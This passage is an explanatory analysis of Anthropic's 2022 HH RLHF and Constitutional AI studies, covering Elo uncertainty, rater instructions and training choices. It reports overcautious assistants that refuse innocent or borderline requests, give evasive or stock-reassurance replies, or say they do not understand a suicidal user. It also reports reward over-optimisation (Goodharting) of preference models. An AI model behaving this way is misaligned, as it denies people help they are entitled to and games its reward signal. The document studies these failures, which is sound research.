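| Standard error of the Elo score | 12 | 13 |
| Standard error of the gap between two snapshots | 17 | 19 |

These figures are for an ideal case in which every snapshot had an equal share of the comparisons, the matches were close, and every choice was independent. Even then, the gap between two snapshots would have to be roughly 35 Elo to reach two standard errors. A trend across a series of snapshots is more reliable than any single point because the errors partly average out.

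The real errors are almost certainly larger, since choices from the same conversation or the same worker tend to agree. If choices come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With four comparisons per conversation, as in April, and a correlation of 0.2, the errors would rise from 12 and 13 Elo to about 15 and 17. Having the same workers make many of the choices could have a similar or larger effect. If 30 people had made all the December choices, each would have judged a given snapshot's helpfulness about 29 times, and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's choices would raise the error from 12 to about 18. Both correlations are invented to illustrate how much the ideal figure could understate the uncertainty.

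The likelihood that Bai and colleagues described in April treats every choice as independent, so error bars calculated from it alone would miss any correlation between choices from the same conversation or worker. *SciArena* estimates its errors by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and refitting the scores to each one. Sampling whole conversations, or all of a worker's choices together, instead of single choices would account for this correlation.

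There are also too few comparisons per pair to show whether the snapshots fit on one scale. The 24 snapshots form 276 possible pairs, which leaves about 37 helpfulness comparisons per pair if workers covered them all equally. A win rate from 37 choices has a standard error of about 8 points, so the ten-point inconsistency in the example of A, B and C would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Later research suggests that close rankings can be fragile even with far more data. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model on Chatbot Arena. They used an approximation to find influential votes, then removed them and refit the scores exactly. Dropping 0.003% of the votes was enough to replace the leader. This is a worst case, because they chose the most influential votes, and losing the same number at random would rarely change the leader. Models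 with similar scores were the easiest to swap.

A typical snapshot's December helpfulness score would have shifted by about 7 Elo points if about nine of its 856 helpfulness comparisons had gone the other way. That shift could reorder two neighbouring snapshots, but it would hardly affect a gap of 100 points.

Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were notably more robust than Chatbot Arena's. They attributed this to MT-bench's expert raters and carefully written prompts. Whether people or language models made the choices had no consistent effect on robustness.

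Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, lists length, position and style among the biases researchers have found in this kind of testing. Showing each model equally often on either side of the screen cancels out a preference for one side. A preference for long replies is harder to correct, because it raises a wordy model's score however many people vote. Findeis adds that raters' choices don't show why one model beats another, and he proposes a method for inferring from them a written list of principles that would explain the results.

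## Why human-feedback training traded one score against the other

In the April study, the helpful-only RLHF assistants had the higher helpfulness Elo and the HH RLHF assistants had the higher harmlessness Elo. Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF improved both qualities by much more than making the models larger did. The HH assistants still became more helpful through training, but less so than assistants trained with the same method on helpfulness data alone.

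This loss might have happened because the two goals conflict, because the models were too small to learn both, or because the comparisons were a poor way to teach harmlessness. The Elo scores don't show which, but the April paper has evidence on all three explanations.

### Training preference models on different mixtures

To study the conflict without running reinforcement learning each time, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on eleven mixtures of data, raising the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons. They then measured how often each model gave the higher score to the reply people had preferred in held-out helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

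The below-chance results mentioned earlier came from models trained on only one of the two kinds of comparison. The reply that does what the user asks is usually labeled better in the helpfulness data and worse in the red-teaming data, so a model trained only on helpfulness data tends to pick the wrong reply to a red-team prompt.

A model trained only on harmlessness data makes the opposite mistake. For *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small preference models on Anthropic's released comparisons, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. One test paired a proper answer to a safe but alarming-sounding question with a needless refusal. The harmlessness-only models preferred the proper answer less than 6% of the time. On an easy set of ordinary requests, they preferred the better reply 18% of the time,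 compared with 87% for the helpfulness-only models.

A single model could still satisfy both sets of comparisons. Red-teaming data contains no innocent requests, so training on it alone doesn't teach a model that the right reply depends on what the user wants. Bai and colleagues suggested that a preference model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data may first identify the kind of conversation, then score the reply accordingly.

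Larger models' accuracy depended less on the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the training data. Their average accuracy across both kinds rose steeply once the data included some of each, then stayed fairly flat across the middle mixtures. Smaller models' accuracy peaked more distinctly at a particular mixture. Bai and colleagues thought larger models might be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

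They also tried changing how much each kind of comparison counted during training, without changing the data. The quantity that training minimised was

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

where each L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the labels, and a larger λ gives the harmlessness comparisons more weight. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. (The paper gives the same figures for the rise in error rate, so they are almost certainly percentage points.)

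Average accuracy was higher when λ, the weight on harmlessness comparisons, was 2 or 3 than when it was 1. The data before the weekly updates had a little over twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, so a weight of 2 or 3 gives the two kinds roughly equal influence. Part of the measured trade-off can therefore come from the proportions of the data, which the researchers could adjust.

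Learning two tasks at once doesn't always create this tradeoff. Bai and colleagues mixed their comparisons with a dataset of human judgments of summaries, and large preference models did as well on both tasks as models trained on each alone. They concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was relatively unusual. This result is evidence against the idea that the models lacked the capacity to learn a second skill.

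### Over-optimising for harmlessness

Earlier in the project, many RLHF assistants gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wrote that this greatly limited the assistants' usefulness, and came to believe that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

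They supported this diagnosis with preference-model scores from the training of one 52-billion-parameter assistant. At intervals during training, the assistant replied to held-out prompts, and they averaged the scores of its replies separately for helpfulness and red-team prompts. They then compared these averages with the same preference model's scores for the replies in the human-labelled comparisons.

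On red-team prompts, the assistant's average score reached the upper tail of the harmlessness data, where few of the replies that people had compared scored. On helpfulness prompts, its average stayed well within the range of the helpfulness data, which suggested that it could still improve. Bai and colleagues expected such an assistant to be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.

The high harmlessness score is the preference model's own estimate, in a range where the model had few human choices to learn from, so the score doesn't prove that people would have found the assistant exceptionally safe.

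The researchers may have made the problem worse by using the preference-model score itself as the reward, so that a one-point gain always earned the same amount. If two replies have equal scores, one extra point raises a reply's predicted win rate from 50% to 73%. If the reply is already three points ahead, another point raises the rate only from 95% to 98%. An assistant could therefore keep earning reward by making safe replies look slightly safer, even when this would hardly change what people preferred.

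Bai and colleagues acknowledged that there was no good reason to use the raw score, except that earlier researchers had done so. They suggested that a different function of the score could focus on discouraging bad replies. They didn't test one, so it isn't clear how much this would have helped.

Replacing the human harm labels doesn't remove the risk of over-training. In December, Bai and colleagues found that RL-CAI models trained for too long could become overly harsh, or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-team prompts. These replies were exaggerated and repetitive, though not evasive.

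### Why a flat refusal scored so well

An assistant can probably score well on red-team prompts just by recognising harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues expected this to be easier to learn than helpfulness, because the same refusal works for a request about bombs and a request about burglary, whereas a helpful reply has to fit each question.

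Another experiment in the April paper suggests that harmful requests were fairly easy to recognise. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using the helpfulness prompts and just ten harmful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the classifier scored 0.94 with the 52-billion-parameter model and 0.86 with a 13-million-parameter model. The red-team prompts in this dataset may be easier to recognise than harmful requests elsewhere, but they were the ones the assistants trained on.

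Once an assistant refuses every harmful request, it has little left to gain on harmlessness. If refusing is the least harmful reply, no other reply should score higher, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't change this.

A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. But the red-teaming data couldn't teach this well, because workers picked the more harmful reply at each turn and the conversation continued from there. Bai and colleagues wrote that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful query might look like. Chehbouni and colleagues also found confused replies among the winning ones, which could have taught an assistant to earn reward by claiming not to understand.

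In December, Bai and colleagues blamed the workers' choices more directly. They wrote that their earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable message it could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They thought the ultimate reason was that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful messages. In a footnote, they added that asking workers to pick the more harmful reply might also have contributed.

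These two explanations call for different remedies. If the main problem was that workers always picked the worse reply, the researchers could ask them to pick the better one. But a worker who cares only about avoiding harm might still choose "I can't answer that" over a careful explanation, because the explanation contains more to object to. To favour the explanation, the instructions would also have to tell workers to value engagement. The researchers added such a rule in December, but only for the comparison tests. They trained that study's HH RLHF assistant on the old harmlessness comparisons, and thought its preference model had probably learned to reward evasiveness from them.

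### The "hostage negotiator" and the partial remedy

Bai and colleagues informally called the assistant they wanted a "hostage negotiator". It would refuse a harmful request but keep talking to the person, explain its objection and perhaps persuade them to give up the plan.

In one of the April paper's sample replies, the final HH assistant refused a harmful request without trying to find out what was going on. When a user asked how to poison a girlfriend, it replied that it was just an automated assistant and couldn't provide that information. LaMDA, a Google chat model whose reply the paper included for comparison, also refused, but it told the user not to do it and asked what the problem was.

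Evasion could also fail people who needed help. When a user asked what to do if they no longer wanted to live, the HH assistant said it didn't understand the question. But when another user feared they had contracted HIV, it responded sympathetically, urged them to get tested and described the support available. For each prompt, the researchers printed the middle-ranked of 17 replies rather than the worst. They excluded the empty replies that the assistant occasionally used to end sensitive conversations.

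The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This gave the assistant more chances to earn reward by being helpful and fewer to refine its refusals. But the harmlessness comparisons still contained few good replies to harmful requests. Asking workers to choose the best reply, as the researchers planned to do later, would have addressed this shortage more directly.

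The remedy may also have limited progress on harmlessness. While training the final HH assistant, Bai and colleagues checked how often it assigned a higher probability to the better of two held-out replies. Its accuracy on harmlessness comparisons didn't seem to improve, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was responsible. In their experience, adjusting the balance between the two goals could produce assistants that avoided nearly every sensitive topic or assistants that almost always engaged. An HH assistant's two scores therefore depended partly on how the researchers set that balance.

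### How much of the tension came from the data

Bai and colleagues attributed the tension partly to their data, which rarely showed a good way to handle a harmful request. They also noted that the tension shrank as preference models grew. They still expected it to be real, and thought caution might reduce performance "on the margin".

Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable when the request itself is harmful. An assistant that declines to explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi is less useful to the person who asked, even if it declines politely. In December, Bai and colleagues had a helpful-only model repeatedly revise its replies to red-team prompts to make them less harmful. Preference models trained on harmlessness data, or on both kinds of data, scored the replies higher with each revision, while a model trained only on helpfulness data scored them lower.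 The revised replies were rarely evasive, so flat refusals don't explain the loss of helpfulness.

But this doesn't have to lower an assistant's helpfulness Elo, which comes from separate conversations in which workers mostly wanted ordinary help. An assistant that could perfectly separate harmful requests from innocent ones could refuse the harmful ones and lose almost no helpfulness on ordinary tasks, such as planning a holiday. Refusals would lower the helpfulness score mainly when an assistant mistook an innocent request for a harmful one or was too cautious about a borderline one.

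The helpfulness conversations included some borderline requests. In a message to their regular workers, the researchers suggested asking for help with tasks that only seemed bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of swearing to make it friendly. An assistant can do this task well and safely if it understands the purpose instead of reacting to the swear words. If larger models are better at telling such requests from harmful ones, this would explain why the conflict shrank with size. Some requests will still have a purpose that nobody can determine from the text, and an assistant then has to risk either helping with harm or refusing someone with a good reason to ask.

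Later research gives some support to both explanations. Tanwar and Atanasova found that models trained on both kinds of comparison often did worse than models trained on one. They also identified the neurons most active on each kind of data, and nearly half of the neurons they linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained on both, activity from a helpfulness-only model and activity from a harmlessness-only model shifted its choices in opposite directions. They concluded that the two goals compete for the same neurons.

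This is evidence of a conflict inside the models, but it doesn't show whether the conflict comes from the goals or the data. Tanwar and Atanasova used Anthropic's original comparisons, so their models learned from the same poor examples of harmlessness. Their models were also small, and the April study found the conflict weakest in large ones.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts more weight on the developers' choices. It discusses models released in 2023, including Meta's Llama 2 chat models, that refused innocent questions because of single words such as "kill". It attributes these refusals to training methods combined with the teams' guidelines for selecting data, and describes changing the training data as the accepted remedy.

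Few of the released comparisons seem to give a clear signal about safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to judge the replies in 49,388 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. The winning reply was safe and the losing reply unsafe in only 8% of the pairs, and the losing reply was safe in 87%. The paper describes losing replies in this dataset as less helpful rather than less safe, so its sample probably included many helpfulness comparisons. The 8% therefore can't be taken as a measure of the red-teaming data alone.

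The April results fit best with a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that the data made worse. The data can account for much of the evasiveness, since the researchers rewarded refusals and had few examples of better replies. The April paper has no experiment that measures the data's share. That would have required training two otherwise identical assistants, one on the original harmlessness comparisons and one on comparisons in which workers chose the best reply.

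## How the December 2022 plot was made

The chart of harmlessness against helpfulness shows snapshots from four reinforcement-learning runs on 52-billion-parameter models: helpful-only RLHF, HH RLHF, RL-CAI, and a variant of RL-CAI in which the labelling model reasoned step by step. Bai and colleagues trained the two human-feedback assistants much as they had in April. The RL-CAI assistants took more preparation because a language model first had to supply examples of harmless replies and then judge which replies were less harmful.

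### Critique and revision

The supervised stage began with the helpful-only RLHF model, which usually gave harmful replies to red-team prompts. After the model answered such a prompt, the researchers told it to criticise its reply for a particular fault, such as encouraging crime or being unsuitable for children, and then to rewrite it. Each pair of critique and rewrite instructions made up one principle. The researchers wrote 16 principles and ran four rounds on every prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round.

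In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gives practical advice. After one critique, the model rewrites the reply to advise against theft and mention food banks. The next critique describes this version as perfect, but the model revises it anyway. The fourth critique is that mentioning that theft is illegal might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the conversation suggests that a child is asking. The final reply leaves out the legal point but still mentions food banks.

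This example is fairly typical. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate, that the first revision usually removed most of the harm, and that later revisions made only minor improvements. They also tried asking for a revision without a critique. A preference model trained on harmlessness gave small models lower scores when they skipped the critique, but large models scored almost as well. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

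Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, but it made the revised replies more varied. That variety helps in the later reinforcement learning stage, because an assistant that starts out giving only harmful replies may take a long time to produce a good one.

The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep it helpful, they mixed in ordinary replies that the helpful-only model had written to helpfulness prompts. Crowdworkers found the resulting model, SL-CAI, more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model, but less helpful than either RLHF assistant. They found it more harmless than helpful-only RLHF but less harmless than HH RLHF.

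### Labels from a language model

For the reinforcement stage, SL-CAI generated two replies to each red-team prompt. The researchers then gave a separate "feedback model" the conversation, a principle, and the two replies, marked (A) and (B). In the plain version of RL-CAI, the feedback model was just a pretrained language model. The researchers had written another 16 principles for this stage and again drew one at random each time. One principle is to choose the less harmful reply while avoiding those that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

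The feedback model didn't have to write an answer. The researchers read off the probabilities it gave to (A) and (B) as the next thing in the text, and rescaled them to add up to 1:

q = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gave (A) a probability of 0.45 and (B) 0.15, q would be 0.75. This number is called a soft label. A human choice, by contrast, is a hard label, recorded as either 1 or 0. The usual way to train a preference model on a soft label is to minimise

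−q · ln P(A > B) − (1 − q) · ln P(B > A)

which is smallest when the preference model's own prediction, P(A > B), equals q. So a close call teaches the preference model to score the two replies almost equally, while a hard label always pushes their scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better here than hard ones. They suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it was 75% sure it was right about 75% of the time.

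The researchers had checked beforehand whether a language model could make such judgements. Their test had 438 pairs of replies, and they had already decided which reply in each pair was better. Of these pairs, 217 were new and deliberately difficult, and in some of them the worse reply was evasive. Large models did well, especially if they reasoned before answering, but the researchers expected only models above 52 billion parameters to match a preference model trained on human labels. By this test, the RL-CAI labels therefore probably came from a slightly weaker judge than such a preference model.

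The researchers combined the feedback model's labels with human choices about helpfulness and trained one preference model on both. The table shows how much data went into each step. (The totals for revisions, sample replies and reinforcement-learning prompts are sums and products of figures in the paper.)

| Step | Red-team side | Helpfulness side |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning SL-CAI | 731,324 revisions, four for each of 182,831 prompts | 270,592 sample replies, two for each of 135,296 prompts |
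| Training the preference model | 182,831 comparisons labelled by a language model | 135,296 comparisons labelled by people |
| Reinforcement learning | 673,973 prompts | 609,596 prompts |

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and a language model wrote the rest after seeing a few examples. No person judged harm at any stage. About 57% of the comparisons concerned harm. In the April data, before the weekly updates, helpfulness comparisons outnumbered harm comparisons by more than two to one.

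### Why the researchers clamped the step-by-step labels

In the chain-of-thought variant, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The researchers prompted it with "Let's think step-by-step" and a few worked examples. They also used the helpful-only RLHF model instead of a pretrained one because it typically reasoned better.

The reasoning usually ended by naming the better reply. Once the model had written that (A) was less harmful, it would give (A) a probability near 1 even when the decision had been close, so its probabilities were no longer a good guide to how sure it should be. Sampling several lines of reasoning for every pair and averaging the results would have restored some of that information, but it would have taken several times as much computation.

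Bai and colleagues instead clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. With a range of 40% to 60%, a label of 99% becomes 60% and a label of 55% stays the same. A range of 20% to 80% slightly improved the results, and 40% to 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the assistants learned to give more extreme replies.

This may be because a prediction of q corresponds to a score gap of ln(q / (1 − q)) in the preference model's formula, so the clamp limits how far apart a single label can push the scores of two replies.

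| Largest label allowed | Score gap the label asks for | Equivalent in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 798 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 241 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 70 |

The score is also the reward in reinforcement learning. If one reply scores 4.6 points higher than another, the assistant has a strong incentive to exaggerate whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring reply. A gap of 0.4 points creates a much weaker incentive in the same direction. A real preference model averages over many labels and won't reproduce these gaps exactly, but the clamp should shrink them.

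Clamping probably also gave harmlessness less weight in the combined reward, because the human helpfulness labels remained hard. Even so, this variant scored slightly higher on harmlessness and slightly lower on helpfulness than plain RL-CAI. The difference is difficult to attribute to the reasoning alone, because the two versions also had different feedback models and only one had clamped labels. If the gap was under about 35 Elo, it could also be sampling error.

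### The four training runs

From this point the researchers used the April settings and the same prompts for all four runs. There were about 1.28 million prompts, slightly more than half of them red-team prompts, compared with roughly half a million prompts in April.

The training runs used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain differences between the runs. A helpful-only assistant and an RL-CAI assistant differed only in their starting points and in the preference models that scored them.

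The runs had different starting points, so the same training count does not mean the same total training effort. RL-CAI's count is zero at the start of reinforcement learning, but by then the model had already learned from about a million revisions and sample replies. The helpful-only model that wrote them had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Three ways of plotting the scores

The December paper presents the crowdworkers' Elo scores in three charts, and the lines on them mean different things.

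On the chart of scores by model size, each point represents one assistant. Each line joins assistants of increasing size that the researchers trained separately by the same method. SL-CAI is one of the methods shown, with its own line.

Another chart follows the reinforcement-learning runs through training, with separate panels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each line joins snapshots of one assistant, from less to more training. In the helpfulness panel, the two RLHF runs start below SL-CAI's score of zero and finish above it.

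The best-known chart combines the two panels for the 52-billion-parameter runs. Each point is again a snapshot, but helpfulness is now on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, so the amount of training no longer has an axis.

| Training sequences | Helpfulness Elo | Harmlessness Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −120 | −80 |
| 100,000 | −20 | −10 |
| 300,000 | 50 | 10 |
| 600,000 | 90 | −5 |

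The training chart would plot each of the last two columns against the first. The combined chart would drop the first column and plot the points (−120, −80), (−20, −10), (50, 10) and (90, −5). The line would climb to the right, then bend downwards. (The harmlessness of the real RLHF runs also fell late in training, which has to do with how the raters treated evasive answers.)

All four runs, including the RL-CAI runs, must have become more helpful during training, since later snapshots lie further to the right. The plot has no axis for the amount of training, so two neighbouring points from different runs may represent very different amounts of it.

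This chart omits the error bars shown on the model-size chart. Each snapshot's true position may differ slightly from its marker on both axes, so a bend in a line that depends on a single snapshot may be noise.

At a given level of helpfulness, the RL-CAI runs scored higher on harmlessness than both RLHF runs, with no great loss of helpfulness in Bai and colleagues' view. The chain-of-thought run scored slightly higher on harmlessness and slightly lower on helpfulness than the plain one. The chart alone can't establish whether the comparison was fair enough to conclude that AI feedback was the better method.

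### When RL-CAI trained for too long

RL-CAI assistants that were trained for too long became harsh or fell back on stock reassurance. Bai and colleagues printed two examples, and in neither did the question suggest that the user needed comforting. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, an over-trained assistant condemned them at length, offered to listen if the user was struggling with such questions, and ended by telling the user that they were valid, valued and cared for. It responded similarly to someone who asked whether white people are superior to other races.

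Preference models make this kind of habit easy for an assistant to pick up because they score one reply at a time and can't penalize a phrase for recurring across conversations. If a kind closing sentence raises the score even slightly, the assistant can get that increase on almost every red-team prompt.

The paper calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large preference model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller preference models on its choices, then trained assistants to score well with the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL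 divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training had changed the assistant, the true score closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β depend on the preference model and its data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. Beyond that distance, the assistant is still learning to please the preference model, but the replies are getting worse. More comparisons gave better true scores and reduced the problem, and larger preference models also did better.

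Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive replies, which explains the warning about preachiness. They also used a mixture of principles, as well as soft or clamped labels. They judged the effect mostly by reading the assistants' replies.

Human helpfulness data also seems to protect against over-training. In their 2023 follow-up, Kundu and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter assistant with a preference model that had learned only from AI labels, based on principles about what is good for humanity. The assistant performed best after about 250 training steps, then became somewhat evasive and steadily less helpful, which would have turned its line back to the left on a chart like December's. A second assistant, whose preference model had also learned from an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons, kept improving.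 Kundu and colleagues thought the missing helpfulness data was the main cause of the first assistant's decline, which suggests that the 135,296 human comparisons did much to keep RL-CAI moving to the right.

### Why a training path is only a rough frontier

Bai and colleagues described the combined chart as a rough outline of each model's Pareto frontier, which contains only points that no other point dominates. Gaining helpfulness along a frontier therefore always means losing harmlessness, so the line can only slope downwards from left to right.

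A training path has no such restriction. In the invented run above, the snapshot at (50, 10) is better on both scores than the two before it, so those two don't belong on a frontier. They are worse because the assistant hadn't finished learning. Only the last two snapshots involve a trade-off.

Even those two may fall well short of what the method could achieve. If the researchers repeated the run with a different mix of data and got a snapshot at (95, 12), it would dominate every snapshot from the first run, though the method was the same. A single path therefore shows only that the method can reach certain scores, and better ones may be possible. Random error complicates this slightly, since the snapshots that appear furthest out are likely to include some that raters favored by chance.

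For the December 2022 plot, Anthropic kept the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness fixed within each run and varied the amount of training. Later researchers have usually drawn frontiers by varying that balance instead. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses five weights between 0.2 and 0.8 and plots the resulting harmlessness and helpfulness. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) also varies the weight, using Anthropic's released comparisons, and trains every model to the same KL divergence so that none is ahead merely because it moved further from its starting point.

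Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, put both kinds of line on the same chart. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters to summarise text, using two preference models with different standards. Some lines followed the checkpoints of a single run that was rewarded by one preference model or by the average of the two. A separate line joined the results of many runs, each with the reward

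(1 − μ) · R₁ + μ · R₂

for a different μ between 0 and 1. The first kind of line shows how one assistant developed, and the second shows what a developer could choose between.

They also found a way to draw the second line with fewer training runs. They averaged the parameters of the assistant trained only on R₁ and the one trained only on R₂ in different proportions, and got a frontier of much the same shape from just these two runs. The method depends on both assistants starting from the same pretrained model and not moving too far from it. Anthropic's helpful-only and HH assistants shared a starting point, so averaging their parameters might have filled in the RLHF side of the December chart, if the method works at that scale.

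Rame and colleagues add that nobody knows the true frontier in a realistic problem, because better data, settings or algorithms could always push it outwards. A frontier has to be defined relative to a particular training procedure. Other results support this. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports seven runs with fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than a run that adjusted the weight during training based on how harmful the assistant currently was. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment*, the new method does no better than standard training when each model gives a single reply, but does better when the system can generate several replies and pick the best.

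Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, and didn't improve the true score an assistant reached at a given distance from its starting point. They warned that this could depend on other settings. If it holds for Anthropic's runs, a different penalty would mostly have moved an assistant along its existing path, while a different balance of data could have produced a new one. In April, for example, a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly corrected the assistants' exaggerated replies to sensitive questions.

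Exploring those balances would have been expensive. Testing five settings for each of the four methods would have required 20 runs of a 52-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers would also have had to make several hundred more choices on each measure to score each extra snapshot as precisely as the existing ones. The two 2026 papers avoided the cost of crowdworkers by having models do the scoring.

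## What the harmlessness score measures when evasive answers are marked down

For the December comparison tests, Bai and colleagues changed the instructions for judging harmlessness. They told raters to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent reply over the more evasive one when the two were similarly harmless. A December harmlessness Elo therefore depends on how a model avoids harm as well as how often.

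### What the raters had to decide

Under this rule, raters choose the less harmful reply and consider evasiveness only when two replies are equally harmless. A curt refusal should still beat thoughtful instructions for making a weapon. But many messages in a sensitive conversation produce two harmless replies, and then the less evasive one should win.

One prompt in the December paper asks for the best career path "if you're a woman". HH RLHF replied that it couldn't respond. The chain-of-thought version of RL-CAI suggested any career the person was passionate about, and advised looking for fair treatment and flexible work. Neither reply is harmful, so a rater following the December rule against evasive answers would choose the second. The earlier instructions didn't give raters that reason to prefer it.

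How much evasiveness lowers the score depends on how strictly raters interpret "similarly harmless". A strict rater might object to something in most explanations and so rarely consider one tied with a refusal, while a lenient rater might prefer a slightly harmful explanation to a refusal. Bai and colleagues don't report how strictly raters interpreted the phrase or how often evasiveness decided the result.

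HH RLHF was trained on the older harmlessness comparisons, which tended to favour evasive answers, so the December raters graded it by a different standard from the one used in its training.

### Why the gap between the two RLHF models narrowed

In April, HH RLHF had a much higher harmlessness Elo than helpful-only RLHF, but in December the two scores were much closer. Bai and colleagues believe that penalising evasiveness lowered the scores of HH RLHF and raised those of helpful-only RLHF.

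A helpful-only model can gain from the rule without becoming safer. Red-teamers often fail to get a harmful reply, even from a model with no harmlessness training. If someone asks an offensive question and the helpful-only model gives a decent answer while HH RLHF refuses, the helpful-only model now wins. Under the old instructions, the refusal might have won because it contained nothing objectionable.

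This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately from the other changes. The raters now came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and the models had changed too. To isolate the instruction's effect, the researchers could have had the same raters judge the same pairs of models under both rules.

### How a rule about ties can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Model E evades every red-team prompt. Model H gives a harmful reply to 40% of them and a good, harmless reply to the rest. Raters always choose an evasive answer over a harmful one, so E wins at least 40% of the comparisons. In the other 60%, both replies are harmless.

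If raters split those ties evenly, E wins 40% + 30% = 70% of all comparisons and leads by 147 Elo. If they instead decide every tie against the evasive response, E wins only 40% and trails by 70. The ranking reverses and the gap shifts by almost 220 points, although neither model's behavior has changed.

More generally, if H gives a harmful reply to a share h of the prompts, E's win rate is

(1 + h) / 2 when raters split ties evenly

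h when evasion loses every tie

| H's harmful replies | E's Elo lead, ties split | E's Elo lead, evasion loses ties |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +35 | −382 |
| 20% | +70 | −241 |
| 40% | +147 | −70 |
| 60% | +241 | +70 |

If raters split ties, E scores higher than H whenever H does any harm, but if they break ties against evasive replies, E scores higher only when H is harmful more than half the time. H could then give a harmful reply to one red-team prompt in five and still have a harmlessness score 241 points above that of E, which never gives one.

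Real raters are less consistent than this. If they follow the rule in half the ties and split the rest evenly, E wins 55% of the comparisons with the original model H and leads by 35 Elo. The ranking reverses only if raters follow the rule in more than two thirds of the ties.

Splitting ties evenly may also understate how well evasive answers did under the earlier instructions, because raters who thought only about harm might have preferred a refusal to an explanation. The April researchers discarded choices that workers marked as unsure. If they discarded every tie in this example, E would win all the remaining comparisons.

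The old rule also can't measure the improvement the researchers wanted to make. Suppose we add a model that never gives a harmful reply and always explains its objections. Under the old rule, with ties split, this model and E each win half their comparisons and get the same score. Under the December rule, the new model scores far higher than E.

### Why HH RLHF's score fell late in training

In the December study, the harmlessness Elo of both RLHF assistants fell in the later stages of training. According to Bai and colleagues, the helpful-only assistant's score probably fell because it was becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. They suspected that the HH assistant's score fell because it was becoming more evasive on red-team prompts, and the raters had instructions to mark down evasive answers.

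An assistant can therefore lose harmlessness Elo by becoming more harmful or by refusing more often. Here are two invented snapshots of one assistant. In these examples, the absolute score counts each harmful reply as 4 and every other reply as 0.

| | Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 10% | 5% |
| Evasive answers | 30% | 70% |
| Good, harmless replies | 60% | 25% |
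| Average harmfulness, from 0 to 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The later snapshot gives harmful replies half as often as the earlier one. Suppose raters prefer a good reply to an evasive one and an evasive one to a harmful one, and choose either reply equally often when both are of the same kind. If the two snapshots' replies are independent, the later snapshot wins about 35% of the comparisons and trails by 106 Elo points. If raters considered only harm, it would win 52.5% and lead by 17 points.

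The real HH assistant showed the same divergence. Its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, while a separate measure of harm kept improving.

### The absolute harmfulness score

That separate measure is the absolute harmfulness score, which rates one model's conversations from 0 to 4 instead of comparing two models. Lower scores are better. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict this rating from the whole conversation, using ratings that red-teamers gave after trying to provoke harm.

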